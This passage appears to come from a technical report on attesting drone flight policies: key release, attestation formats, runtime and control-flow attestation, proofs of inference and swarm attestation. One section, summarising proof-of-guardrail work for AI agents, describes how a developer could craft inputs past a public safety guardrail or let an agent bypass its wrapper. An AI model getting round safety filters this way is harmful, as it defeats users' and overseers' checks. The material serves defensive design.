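The simplest fix is to replace the gateway with one that forwards the encrypted traffic without decrypting it. The new gateway can't inspect requests, but it probably has little reason to when the traffic is only between drones and a single server. If the existing gateway has to stay, the drone and the server can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and commit to that channel's key. Spina and colleagues know of products that do this, though no standard for it exists yet. The last option is to attest the gateway too, but the operators then have to rely on it to behave correctly.

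Reconnecting can weaken the defence as well. TLS lets two parties resume an earlier session with less work, which helps a drone that keeps losing its link. But a resumed session includes no new evidence, so the server relies on the old report. One form of resumption also lets the client send data in its first message, which an attacker can record and send again. Spina and colleagues recommend disabling this "early data" wherever a connection depends on attestation. For other forms of resumption, they recommend disabling them, limiting them to the reporting interval, or having the checking party ask for a current status first.

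#### Binding several processors to one session

A drone whose flight controller has its own attestation key sends two reports, and the server needs to know that both came from the same drone. Spina and colleagues' method for GPUs would also apply here. The GPU's nonce is a fixed function of the main processor's nonce and the session's public key, so the server can calculate the expected value, and an old report from another device will not match. A live relay attack would still succeed, because a dishonest operator could pass the calculated nonce to a controller in a different drone. The server therefore also needs a record of which controller belongs in which drone.

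### Who carries the result

In RFC 9334's passport model, the drone carries the attestation result, while in its background-check model, the relying party asks the server for it. Either model works at the launch pad because all parties are in contact with the server.

The passport model suits a platform that will lose contact. Suppose the second operator has a charging station at a remote site with no reliable link to base. Under the background-check model, a drone that arrives while the link is down has to wait outside. With a passport, the station needs only the server's public key, which it stored in advance. However, the result doesn't reflect anything that has happened since the server issued it, so its lifetime needs to match how long drones stay out of contact.

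If a passport is only a signed message, anyone who records it over the radio can also present it. To prevent this, the server should include the drone's public key in the passport, and the station should send its own nonce for the drone to sign with the matching private key.

Birkholz and colleagues note that when a station accepts passports, a common format matters more for results than for evidence, because the station has to read the result but never sees the evidence. With background checks, the relying party forwards the evidence and need not understand it. The evidence may still reveal details of the drone's software that the drone's operator may not want to show the relying party's operator.

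The architecture also allows a mixture of the two models, which suits the inspection drones. The launch system runs a background check while the drone is on the pad, then gives the drone the result to carry as a passport.

### Releasing the policy's key

So far, a failed check prevents take-off only if the launch system can block it. The authorising body therefore encrypts version 7's weights, and the server withholds the key from a drone that fails, leaving it with no policy to fly with. Spina and colleagues call this pattern "State-Gated I/O". In Arm's server-class TEE, attestation likewise lets the owner establish trust in a protected environment before giving it any secrets, according to IETF's *CCA Reference Attestation Token* (2026).

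There is a circularity to resolve first. The server wants to see the hash of version 7's weights before it releases the key, but the drone can't hash the decrypted weights until it has the key. The exchange can solve this in two rounds:

1. The drone attests its boot chain, rule set, manifest and loader, the program that will decrypt the weights. Its evidence commits to a public key that it created for this session.
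2. If the evidence passes, the server encrypts the weights' key so that only the matching private key can recover it, and sends it with a second nonce.
3. The loader decrypts the weights into memory, hashes them as it goes, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the manifest. The hash also extends the measurement register.
4. The drone signs a second report, which now includes the weights. The launch system clears the drone only on the strength of this report.

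If the exchange stopped after the first round, the operators would have evidence that the drone was fit to receive version 7, but no evidence that the drone had loaded it.

The commitment to the session key matters most in the second step, because without it the laptop in the workshop would receive the key to the weights.

Withholding the key also doesn't stop the drone from running a policy it can already read. If an unencrypted copy of version 6 is still in storage, an intruder can load that instead. The operators have to delete old copies. A loader that refuses unencrypted weights also helps, as long as it is running.

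#### After the key is out

The server cannot take back a key it has released. Spina and colleagues write that if a later check fails, the system revokes the keys and the workload "effectively becomes inert". That is true of a program that must request its key each time it opens a file, but a drone that has already decrypted 2 GiB of weights into memory will keep flying with them even if the server deletes the key.

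If an intruder or a dishonest operator copies the key or the decrypted weights, version 7 can never be made secret again. Giving each drone its own key would not help much, because every drone decrypts the same weights. The authorising body can encrypt version 8 under a new key and release that key only to drones that pass attestation, but this does not protect version 7.

Credentials that somebody else checks are easier to withdraw. The server could release a certificate, valid for one mission, that every drone must present to the charging station or the client's site network. When the certificate expires, the drone loses access even if it kept a copy. A sensible design encrypts the weights to control who can start flying with version 7, and also issues short-lived credentials to control what a drone can do afterwards.

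Key release also creates a way to lose an aircraft. If the drone's computer restarts in flight, its memory is empty and the weights in storage are encrypted. It can't get the key again during the 20 minutes without contact. One solution is sealing, in which the TPM chip stores a copy of the key and releases it only when its registers hold the expected values. The drone can then restart alone, but the chip has no list of withdrawn versions, so the sealed copy still works after the authorising body withdraws version 7. The alternative is a simple landing routine that needs no neural network and stays unencrypted, which an aircraft flying over people needs anyway.

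### The exchange in bytes and seconds

The estimates below assume a radio link of 250 kilobits per second with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, and a drone that decrypts and hashes its weights at 500 MB per second. Each TPM signature takes 550 milliseconds, as in the measurement quoted earlier. The measurement log is 6 kB and the certificates are 3 kB.

| Step | Size of message | Time |
|---|---|---|
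| Open the encrypted session | 3 kB | 0.30 s |
| Send the first challenge | 0.1 kB | 0.05 s |
| Sign the first report | None | 0.55 s |
| Send the report, log and certificates | 9.3 kB | 0.35 s |
| Check them, then send the key and second nonce | 0.3 kB | 0.07 s |
| Decrypt and hash the weights | None | 4.30 s |
| Sign the second report | None | 0.55 s |
| Send the second report | 0.5 kB | 0.07 s |
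| Check it and send the signed result | 1 kB | 0.10 s |
| Total | About 14 kB | About 6.3 s |

Reading the weights takes about two thirds of the time, and the drone has to read them anyway to fly. Attestation adds about two seconds, mostly while the TPM signs. The signed part of each report is only a few hundred bytes, because the register condenses the whole boot chain into one hash. Sending the weights for the server to check would take about 19 hours over the same link.

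A slower radio makes little difference unless it is very slow. At 10 kilobits per second, sending the 14 kB would take about 11 seconds. In that case, the server could reduce the transfer by storing each drone's certificates and requesting only the log entries that differ from the expected ones.

### EAT and EAR

The two operators' systems can exchange these messages only if they use the same format. The IETF's standard for evidence is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed set of named statements, called claims, about things such as the device's identity, its software and the nonce. A sender can write it as readable JSON text or in a compact binary form that suits a slow radio link.

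*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), still a draft, defines a companion format for the verifier's conclusions, known as EAR. Every EAR must identify the verifier, give the time of issue and contain a separate appraisal for each component the verifier checked, so a drone's main computer and flight controller would each have an entry. Each component's status is one of four values: "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" (the verifier found a serious problem) or "none" (the verifier makes no claim). Any overall status can be no better than the worst component's.

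An EAR can hold two nonces of 8 to 64 bytes each. One comes from whoever requested the result and shows that the result is new, and the other comes from the evidence. The launch system should require both, because a server could sign a new result about old evidence.

Several fields that the drones need are optional, including the expiry time, both nonces and the identifiers of the appraisal rules. A supplier can produce valid EARs that never expire, so the operators should specify which optional fields they require.

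Missing information is a bigger risk. Fossati and colleagues give an example in which a protected environment has the status "affirming" although the record contains no claim about the programs inside it. The verifier recognised the environment but may not have had reference values for its software, and the draft leaves the relying party to finish the appraisal. A launch system that reads only the status would clear a drone whose policy nobody had checked. The system also has to look for an explicit claim about the executable files and for the hash of version 7's manifest. The operators would have to add the hash as an extension because the draft defines no field for a policy version.

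### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), designed for software agents, combines evidence, a build record and the verifier's conclusion in one EAT. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would provide vendor-neutral governance. It also reported nearly 135,000 downloads of the package in ten weeks, but automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of how many organisations use it.

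The package page for *TRACE* describes version 0.1 as a developer preview and prints a sample record. Its fields are as follows:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | TRACE v0.1 | The format and its version |
| `iat` | 1750676142 | The time of issue, in seconds since 1970 |
| `subject` | A payments agent | The agent that the record describes |
| `model` | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a `weights_digest` | The model and the hash of its weights |
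| `runtime` | AMD SEV-SNP, with a measurement | The hardware and what it measured |
| `policy` | A `bundle_hash`, version 1.2.0, "enforce" | The rule set, and whether the system applies it |
| `data_class` | Confidential | The sensitivity of the data |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash and a count of 3 | The agent's calls to outside tools |
| `build_provenance` | SLSA level 2, a builder and a hash | How the software was made |
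| `appraisal` | "Affirming", with a verifier and its rules | The verifier's conclusion |
| `transparency` | A registry entry | A public log of records |
| `cnf` | A public key | A key with which the holder can prove that the record is its own |

Keeping `weights_digest` separate from `bundle_hash` is the most useful feature for policy attestation, because a reader can see when the rule set changed but the model did not, or the reverse. Neither hash identifies the combination, so a verifier still has to check that both belong to the same authorised version.

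The sample also shows why someone has to check a record's contents as well as its form. Its time of issue decodes to 23 June 2025, but its registry entry is dated 23 June 2026. This is presumably a slip in an illustration, but a launch system that enforced a maximum age would reject the record. The sample also has no nonce or expiry time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* compares TRACE to a tamper-proof receipt. The comparison is apt because a receipt documents a past event. A system that needs to know the agent's current state would have to add a challenge.

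Outsiders can't recompute the model's hash because Anthropic does not publish the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though *TRACE* describes each field as independently verifiable. The AMD processor's measurement could cover the weights only if the model ran on that machine. If the agent sends its requests to a model on another company's servers, the hash is only that company's own claim about the model it runs. The inspection drones avoid this problem because each one carries its own weights.

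A more basic problem for the operators is that TRACE's list of supported hardware includes no TPM, DICE or TrustZone, the roots of trust that a small drone is likely to have. Version 0.1 supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, plus an option named `opaque` that users have to request from the maintainers. The next version adds other GPUs with confidential computing. The operators could use TRACE for the server at base, or for a software agent that plans the inspections in a data centre. For the drones, they could copy TRACE's separate fields for model and rule set into an ordinary EAT.

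## Checking that the policy stays in force during the mission

The exchange at the launch pad shows that a drone has loaded version 7, but not that version 7 stays in force for the next 45 minutes. Security engineers call this a time-of-check gap. A system checks something at one moment and relies on it later, so an attacker can change it in between.

### How an attested policy can stop flying the drone

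The drone hashes its weights once, then reads them from memory for every steering decision. An attacker who takes over the kernel can overwrite the weights in memory, while the file in storage still matches the manifest and the measurement register still holds its value from take-off. An attacker can also change what the drone does without altering the code or the weights. In return-oriented programming, the attacker overwrites the stored addresses that tell a program where to continue. This makes fragments of approved code run in an unintended order without changing the code's hash.

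Another process can also take over the motors while the attested network keeps running correctly. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) tested this in a simulated swarm whose vehicles exchange commands through ROS 2, a messaging framework for robots. A safety board could veto dangerous commands. In one attack, a tampered process ignored the veto and flew a drone towards a building. The autopilot received about 18 unsafe commands per run, and the drone hit the building at 4.94 metres per second every time. The comparison set-up was identical except that an independent gate enforced the veto instead of leaving it to the process.

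The third possibility can occur without an attacker. Many drones have a simple fallback controller that takes over when the main policy is late or reports a fault. If it takes over one minute after take-off, version 7 is idle for the other 44 minutes, but every measurement is still correct. An attacker can also cause this just by slowing the main policy down, for example by giving the processor other work. The manifest should therefore list the fallback controller, and the evidence should record which controller is flying the drone.

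A drone can narrow these gaps by repeating its measurements, recording what its software does, tying each output to the program that produced it, or proving mathematically that a calculation was done correctly. In roughly that order, the methods become stronger and need more resources, but the later ones cover less of the machine.

### Repeated measurement

Spina and colleagues sort the evidence into three layers, which together produce one verdict.

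| Layer | What it checks | When | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The hardware's identity, the firmware and the boot chain | Mainly at start-up | Pass or fail |
| Image | The software files, the model and its guardrail settings | At start-up and whenever a packaged program starts or stops | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | The kernel in memory, and what the programs are doing | At every reporting interval | Pass, alert or fail |

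A failure in any layer withdraws trust immediately. An alert notifies the operators without withdrawing trust, and they can use it to refine their description of normal behaviour before enforcing it.

Only the runtime layer covers the period after take-off. It checks the kernel by hashing the tables that direct system calls and interrupts, and by comparing the loaded kernel modules with a list of permitted ones. It checks applications by monitoring which programs start, which connections they open and how they use the kernel. On a drone, the application checks should detect a new process that begins sending motor commands, provided the list of permitted processes is strict.

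Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough privilege can evade these checks by using tracing hooks to redirect kernel functions without changing either table. They advise suppliers to search for such hooks, and require those who don't to disclose the gap. File measurements may also miss code that an interpreted language such as Python loads while running.

Another gap, which matters more for a neural network, is that the framework checks the weights when the machine decrypts them, but its runtime layer never rechecks them. The drones' operators could add a recheck using the Merkle tree from the manifest. At a 30-second interval, a 45-minute flight has 90 reports, so checking six of the 512 blocks each time covers the whole file once. Six blocks take about 0.05 seconds at the 500 MB per second assumed earlier, but an altered block could still go unnoticed for 43 minutes.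 Checking every block each time would take 4.3 of every 30 seconds, which may be too much for a processor that also has to fly the drone. It would take less computation to mark the weights' memory as read-only and rely on the kernel checks to detect whether anyone has lifted that restriction.

#### Choosing the interval

With the framework's dead man's switch, silence counts as failure after twice the reporting interval. The distance a drone can cover in that time is

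$$d = 2Tv$$

where *T* is the interval and *v* the speed. At a 30-second interval and 20 metres per second, the drone can travel 1.2 km before silence counts as failure. At the framework's default of 60 seconds, it can travel 2.4 km. If the nearest public road is 200 metres from the site, the formula gives an interval of 5 seconds, and a full check of the weights would take up most of it.

A report that shows a problem alerts the operators sooner than a timeout does. It arrives within about one interval, in which the drone in the first example flies 600 metres. This distance and the one for a timeout cover only the flight until the operators find out. Stopping the drone takes longer and requires a working link.

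The timer's location also matters. In the framework, the publisher component sends out the verdicts and declares a failure when the machine it reports on goes silent. If the publisher is on board the drone, it loses contact when the drone does and can't report the failure. The framework has a second timer at the receiving end, which marks a machine as untrusted if no signed message arrives in time. The inspection drones depend on this second timer, although ordinary radio gaps would also set it off.

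*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* argues that a verdict on a moving vehicle is useful only if the evidence is valid, recent and complete before a physical deadline, such as the moment when the vehicle can no longer brake. The deadline shifts with the vehicle's state, and the verdict has four possible outcomes instead of the usual pass or fail. In experiments that combined simulated vehicle movements with the measured behaviour of a real TPM and verifier, the attestation interval mattered about as much as the delay in reaching a decision. The interval is also easier to change, because that requires no new hardware.

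The interval between reports also has a lower limit. Spina and colleagues warn that collecting evidence must not interrupt a control loop, and that an interval shorter than one control cycle adds no security. The fastest loop in the ArduPilot autopilot runs 400 times a second, so a 30-second interval spans 12,000 cycles and leaves plenty of time for an attacker to corrupt the drone and repair it between reports. The framework recommends letting the base request an extra measurement at any time, mainly for audits and incidents. Sending some of these requests at random times would also make it harder for an attacker to time a repair.

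#### When a check fails in the air

Spina and colleagues recommend full redeployment for a machine that fails, meaning the operator starts a replacement that has to pass attestation from the beginning. That works for a cloud server, but an operator can't do it for a drone flying at 80 metres.

Li, Wang and Zhang note in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that security tools commonly crash a program when they detect a violation, which is unacceptable when the program controls a physical machine, so they propose a recovery method called Gecko. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* describes a milder case. An attack left the safety board without a reliable clock, and because the board could not determine the age of its sensor data, it vetoed every command and kept a healthy vehicle on the ground for the whole run. Vetoing every command is safe before take-off, but a drone already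 in the air needs some controller to keep issuing commands.

If a check fails, the inspection drones should hand control to their simple landing routine, which should run on a separate processor that the main computer cannot alter. An alert might justify only an early return to base.

### Attesting what the software did

Unlike repeated measurement, which takes snapshots, control-flow attestation records the path a program took through its code. The permitted jumps form the program's control-flow graph, most of which a compiler can work out in advance. If the record contains a jump that is not in the graph, someone has probably hijacked the program.

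#### DIAT and data from other drones

*DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani et al., 2019) applies this to autonomous devices that depend on each other's data. In the paper's example, three drones fly side by side and one meets an obstacle. Before it swerves, it needs its neighbour's position and has to know that malware on the neighbour hasn't changed the reported position.

The drone sends its neighbour a request with a nonce. One monitor on the neighbour traces which software modules handle the position data, and a second records the control flow of those modules only. The neighbour signs the position together with the record. The first drone then checks that every recorded jump is in the modules' control-flow graphs and that no loop ran a suspicious number of times.

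DIAT keeps the record short by counting how often each jump occurred and discarding most of the order. Producing one GPS position involved 22,249 jumps but only 173 different ones, so counting them this way cut the record from about 178 kB to 2.8 kB. The receiver needs only the graph to check the record, whereas earlier methods required a database of every valid path.

Abera and colleagues built DIAT into the PX4 autopilot on a Pixhawk, a small open-source flight controller. Attesting a GPS position took 835 milliseconds, and verifying it took 849. If the two steps run one after the other, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 34 metres before they finish, which is a long way for aircraft in close formation. GPS data was a favourable case because only one of the 13 running modules handled it, whereas 12 handled battery status. In simulations with up to 10,000 devices, the method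 added about 400% overhead compared with ordinary authentication in most arrangements.

DIAT's prototype ran on a processor that lacked the hardware to isolate the modules from each other, so the experiment measured the method's speed but did not test its main security assumption. DIAT also assumes that sensors are honest and that attackers use only software. It cannot detect an attack that changes a variable without changing the path the program takes through its code.

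This last limit is serious for neural networks, because the program that runs a network performs much the same multiplications in the same order whatever the weights are. An intruder who replaced version 7's weights in memory with version 6's would leave the control flow almost unchanged, and the record would look normal.

#### ARI and the whole mission

DIAT answers one request at a time, but an autonomous drone may receive no requests for most of its flight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) modelled *ARI* on the flight recorder and attested the entire mission. They also recorded timing, because a correct steering command that arrives late can crash an aircraft. One attack they consider manipulates GPS signals to make a control task's running time irregular, which is enough to destabilise the vehicle.

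ArduCopter, the ArduPilot version for multirotor drones, produced more than 3.1 million control-flow events per second in a test flight. Applying existing methods directly slowed it by 522%, too much for it to fly. ARI therefore records only part of the execution. It divides the software into isolated compartments and records the control flow and important variables inside those that the developer marks as critical. It records only the timed transfers between the others. Without this isolation, an attacker could hijack an unrecorded compartment and use it to interfere with a recorded one.

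Wang and colleagues tested ARI on five applications: ArduCopter, a rover, a syringe pump, a house alarm and an oxygen concentrator. Average overhead was at most 17.2%, with the compartments for ArduCopter's attitude controller, which keeps the aircraft level, marked as critical. On a real quadcopter, 22 tasks slowed by 4% to 30%, but each task's average execution time stayed within its limit. An occasional slow run could still exceed the limit. They analyzed the worst case only for the pump and the oxygen concentrator.

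The more serious delay comes after the flight. With the attitude controller marked as critical, an hour's mission produced a 0.65 GB log, which would take almost six hours to send over a 250 kilobit-per-second link. Wang and colleagues expect operators with limited connections to collect the logs when the mission ends. Checking a log then took a workstation up to 10.37 minutes per hour of flight. For 40 drones flying 45 minutes each, one machine would need up to about five hours, although several machines can share the work. Operators using ARI could therefore learn in the evening that a drone was hijacked that morning, too late to stop the flight.

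The results also depend on the developer's choice of compartments. In a study with 21 developers, 93.7% of first attempts could detect the attacks they were meant for. The default settings slowed the software by 41.6% on average, compared with 10.6% for the participants' own versions. Most of the failed attempts came from participants with no experience of robotic vehicles. The researchers recruited people they already knew, and most had a background in security, so an ordinary drone manufacturer might do worse.

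ARI can protect chosen variables as well as control flow, but its ArduCopter tests marked at most 18 variables for protection. Two gigabytes of weights still need the read-only memory or repeated hashing described above.

#### Work since ARI

Later research has tried to reduce the delay and overhead. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARTO*, argue that remote attestation detects attacks too late for a real-time machine, while checking everything on board is too slow. In their design, the vehicle checks short segments of the program's execution path, records which ones it has already validated, and leaves the complete check to a remote verifier. It also checks where critical variables get their values. They report that the overhead stayed within real-time limits on robotic vehicle autopilots. On the inspection drones, this design would stop some attacks in flight and detect others afterwards.

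Most hardware methods for speeding up the recording need custom chips. *RunPBA* (2025) avoids this by using security features that some microcontrollers already have. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of proving that a device with real-time deadlines ran a particular piece of code.

DIAT and ARI record how software runs on an ordinary processor (CPU), but a drone's neural network may well run on a GPU. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards control-flow attestation for programs that use both the CPU and the GPU. Without such attestation, the record shows that the autopilot called the network but not what happened inside the GPU.

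### Tying each output to the program that produced it

A user who receives an answer from a software agent wants to know whether it went through the safety filter that the developer advertises. This is a simpler question than whether the whole machine behaved. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that attaches evidence of this filtering to each response.

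The developer puts the guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program that handles everything the agent receives and sends. A TEE measures the wrapper, and the developer's private agent loads afterwards, so its instructions stay secret. When the agent answers a request *x* with a response *r*, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with

$$d = H(x \,\|\, r)$$

The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code, hashes the request and response to get *d*, and compares both values with those in the signed document. A different guardrail would change the measurement, and an edited response would change *d*.

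Jin and colleagues tested it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on platforms such as Telegram. The checks detected every alteration to the guardrail's code, the signed document or the response, as they should if the implementation is correct. Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, $0.192 instead of $0.0104, mainly because the TEE needs much more memory than a small server has.

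The paper warns against presenting the result as proof of safety. In its tests, one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, found only 54% of the unsafe content. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail, find inputs that get past it, and present valid proofs with the harmful answers. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may also be able to bypass the wrapper, so the paper suggests letting developers load only text instructions.

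Another weakness of the experiment is that the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, which the wrapper contacted over the internet. The signed document therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to a service and used the reply, but not which weights the service ran. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust those services.

#### Applying this to steering commands

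The inspection drones could use the same idea to close the gap left by rival processes and idle policies. If the network issues 20 steering commands per second, or one every 50 milliseconds, the drones cannot attest each command separately, because the TEE in this experiment and a TPM both take longer than 50 milliseconds to sign.

Authenticating commands with a shared secret key is much faster than signing each one. The measured program that runs the network attaches a short check value to each command, computed with a key it shares only with the flight controller. The flight controller rejects any command without a valid check value, unless the fallback controller is officially in charge. It also adds each accepted command to a running hash with the extend rule. At a 30-second reporting interval, one signature covers 600 commands, and the report can include how many came from the network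 and how many from the fallback.

If the flight controller has not been compromised and nobody has extracted the key, this shows that the attested program was flying the drone, but not that it used the right weights for each command.

### Proving the calculation without trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of inference needs no trusted chip to show that the network's calculation was correct. The authorising body publishes a commitment *C* to the weights *W*, a short value that fixes them in the way a hash does. For an input *x* and an output *y*, the drone's computer then produces a proof that

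$$C = \text{Commit}(W) \quad \text{and} \quad y = f_W(x)$$

where *f* is the calculation that the network performs. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the checker also learns nothing about the weights beyond what the output gives away.

It may seem odd that checking can be easier than calculating. A method by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows the principle for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Suppose someone claims that *A* × *B* = *C* for three *n* × *n* matrices. The checker picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

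$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This test takes about 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ for ordinary matrix multiplication. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime *p*, the test misses a false claim with a probability of at most 1/*p*. Proofs of inference use more elaborate tests of this kind. They represent the network as a long list of equations, and the prover commits to the intermediate values before it learns the random challenge.

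Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot, because the prover has to encode and commit to the whole calculation as well as perform it. Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive and use a TEE instead. They cite work from 2017 and 2024 and did not measure any proofs themselves, so their conclusion may be out of date for small networks.

Any proving time that a supplier quotes can be judged against the drone's deadlines. If a proof has to arrive before each steering command, the network's calculation and the proof together must take less than 50 milliseconds. For ArduPilot's fastest loop, the limit would be 2.5 milliseconds. At a hypothetical one second per proof, proving the 54,000 commands of a 45-minute flight would take 15 hours.

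Proofs after landing are more realistic. During the flight, the drone stores each input and output and signs a running hash of them. After landing, the server requests proofs for 100 commands chosen at random. If another policy produced 5% of the commands, the chance that all 100 samples miss them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it produced a single command out of 54,000, the server has less than a 0.2% chance of picking it. Random proofs could show convincingly that version 7 computed most of the recorded commands, but probably not that it computed the one before a crash, so the server can request that proof specifically.

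Proving systems work with whole numbers, so the network has to use rounded arithmetic. The authorising body should test exactly this rounded version and list it in the manifest. Otherwise the proof applies to a slightly different network from the one running on the platform.

The proof appeals to the two operators because it holds even if one of them has opened the drone and extracted every key, so they can check the calculation without a trusted chip. But one operator could still fly the drone with version 6 on a second computer while version 7 runs with its output unused, and every proof about version 7 would be valid. To rule this out, the other operator needs independent evidence of what the motors did and what the camera recorded, which requires trusted hardware or an outside observer.

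### Unfamiliar input

Like the launch check, all of these methods compare the drone with a specification and leave the specification itself untested.

| Method | What it compares with the specification | How a drone could pass and still fly badly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement | Files, kernel and processes, with lists of permitted ones | The permitted network misjudges a distance |
| Control-flow attestation | The path through the code, with the permitted jumps | The code runs correctly and computes a bad turn |
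| Output binding | The source of each command, with the measured program | The measured program issues a dangerous command |
| Proof of inference | The output, with what the approved weights would produce | The approved weights produce a wrong output |

Suppose that version 7 passed all its tests in dry weather, and a drone running it inspects a solar farm after rain. The wet panels reflect the sky, and the network misclassifies the reflection as open air, so the drone steers downwards. Every attestation report still correctly identifies the policy as version 7, because the network's weights have not changed.

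Otsuka and colleagues similarly argue that a credential verifying what a software agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They attribute this to randomness, since the same model can answer the same request differently each time. The drone's problem would remain even if its network always gave the same output for the same input, because nobody has tested the network on every scene the drone may meet.

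An independent gate can help here because it checks the command itself, regardless of where it came from. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, a forged mission sent a drone towards a building through otherwise uncompromised software, and the gate's veto stopped the drone about 6 metres from the building in every run. A similar gate could stop version 7 above the wet panels, provided it measures height with a sensor that works despite reflections.

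## Attesting a fleet over unreliable links

An in-flight report helps the operators only once it reaches the base. Suppose all 40 drones are in the air and share one 250-kilobit-per-second radio channel. Some are behind a hill or a building and can reach the base only by passing messages through other drones, in a multi-hop network whose links change as the drones move.

If the base already holds every drone's certificates, each check uses a 100-byte challenge and a 500-byte signed report. Checking all 40 drones would take 24 kB and less than a second of radio time if they were all in direct range. Relaying adds to this because every hop uses the shared channel again. Suppose the base can reach only one drone, which passes messages to two others, each of which passes them to two more, and so on. The challenges then travel 183 hops in total, and the reports travel the same number back, so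 the checks need 110 kB and 3.5 seconds. If the drones are in a line along a pipeline, the total rises to 820 hops each way, and the checks need 492 kB and 16 seconds.

Those times are acceptable for a fleet this small. Lost messages are a bigger problem. If each hop delivers a message 95% of the time, a drone six hops away has only a 54% chance of receiving its challenge and returning its report on the first attempt. Resending can recover messages lost at random, but it doesn't help when a drone in the middle of the route has flown out of range.

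Collective attestation, also called swarm attestation, shares the checking among the devices, so that the base receives one combined report.

### SEDA's tree of checks

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, in *SEDA* (2015), described the first such protocol. Before deployment, the operator gives each device a signing key, an identity certificate and a code certificate, which states that a particular software hash is valid for that device. When two devices become neighbours, they check each other's certificates, store each other's expected hash and agree on a shared key. A check of the 40 drones would then run as follows:

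1. The base sends a nonce to any one drone, the initiator.
2. The initiator creates a session number and sends it to its neighbours, each with a new nonce. They pass the session number on in the same way. Each drone treats the first sender as its parent and turns away later ones, so the links in use form a spanning tree, which connects every drone without loops.
3. Each drone measures its software and computes a message authentication code (MAC), a check value made with the key it shares with its parent. The parent computes the same value from the expected hash, and passes the drone if the two match.
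4. Each drone also reports two totals for the drones below it: β, the number that passed, and τ, the number that took part.
5. The initiator signs the final totals together with its own measurement and the base's nonce.

A drone *j* works out its totals from the reports of its children *l*:

$$\beta_j = \sum_l (b_l + \beta_l), \qquad \tau_j = \sum_l (1 + \tau_l)$$

where *b* is 1 for a child that passed and 0 for one that failed. The base accepts the fleet if both totals are 39 and the initiator's own software is valid. It checks one report signature, however many drones there are.

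Asokan and colleagues simulated networks of 10 to 1,000,000 devices, using the speeds of two small processors and a delay of 20 milliseconds per radio link. The time to attest the whole network grew with the logarithm of the number of devices in a tree, and in proportion to the number in a chain or a star. Checking each device separately took time proportional to the number of devices in a tree, and to its square in a chain.

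The initiator's signature was the slowest step, at an estimated 57 seconds on the 8 MHz processor and 0.35 seconds on the 24 MHz one. Any other device with three neighbours needed about 0.6 seconds on the slower processor and 9 milliseconds on the faster one. The formula behind these times does not include hashing a large file, so the 4.3 seconds a drone takes to read its weights would be added to them.

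The security proof covers attackers who alter software and control every message, but it assumes that all devices stay connected, that the network's layout doesn't change during a run, and that nobody blocks messages or physically attacks a device. Asokan and colleagues mention surveillance drones as a case where physical security may be infeasible. An attacker who extracts one device's keys can forge the results for that device and every device below it. In the binary tree of 40 drones, capturing one drone just below the initiator could falsify up to 24 results. Asokan and colleagues suggest having both the parent and the grandparent check each device, which works as long as the attacker hasn't captured two neighbours.

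### What a yes-or-no answer hides

The table compares the two methods for the same two-way tree of drones. The byte count for SEDA is the sum of the published maximum for each device, assuming the drones have no neighbours outside the tree.

| | 40 separate reports | SEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, counting every hop | 366 | 119 |
| Bytes sent | 110 kB | At most 7.2 kB |
| Radio time | 3.5 s | 0.2 s |
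| Report signatures the base checks | 40 | 1 |
| What the base learns | The version on each drone | Two totals and the initiator's version |

SEDA's figures are based on 20-byte MACs and 160-bit keys, which are short by current standards. Longer ones might double the byte count, but the total would still be a small fraction of 110 kB.

Suppose one drone other than the initiator still runs version 6. If its parent expects version 7, the totals are β = 38 and τ = 39, and the base rejects the fleet. The operators don't learn which drone failed, so they have to distrust all 40 or query them one by one. An unreachable drone with no drones below it would give β = 38 and τ = 38, because SEDA leaves it out of both totals. The operators could use this difference to tell a missing drone from an outdated one, although Asokan and colleagues treat the two alike.

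The opposite error, accepting a fleet that includes an outdated drone, is more dangerous. In SEDA, a device that updates its software sends the new certificate to its neighbours, which then change the hash they check it against. A drone that missed the update to version 7 sends no new certificate, so its neighbours still check it against version 6, whose certificate still has a valid signature. Both totals come to 39, and the base accepts the fleet. SEDA would detect a drone that installed version 7 and then went back to version 6, because its neighbours would already have switched to the version 7 hash.

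The drones should therefore check each other against the authorising body's current signed list, and the combined report should include the hash of the manifest they checked for and identify the drones that passed. SIMPLE+, the protocol whose devices all share two secret keys, records each device's result in one bit, so the results for 40 drones take 5 bytes, compared with 40 bytes for a one-byte version code per drone. A single yes-or-no answer for the whole network saves a worthwhile amount of data only in huge networks, since one bit for each of a million devices comes to 125 kB.

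### Signatures, lists and moving networks

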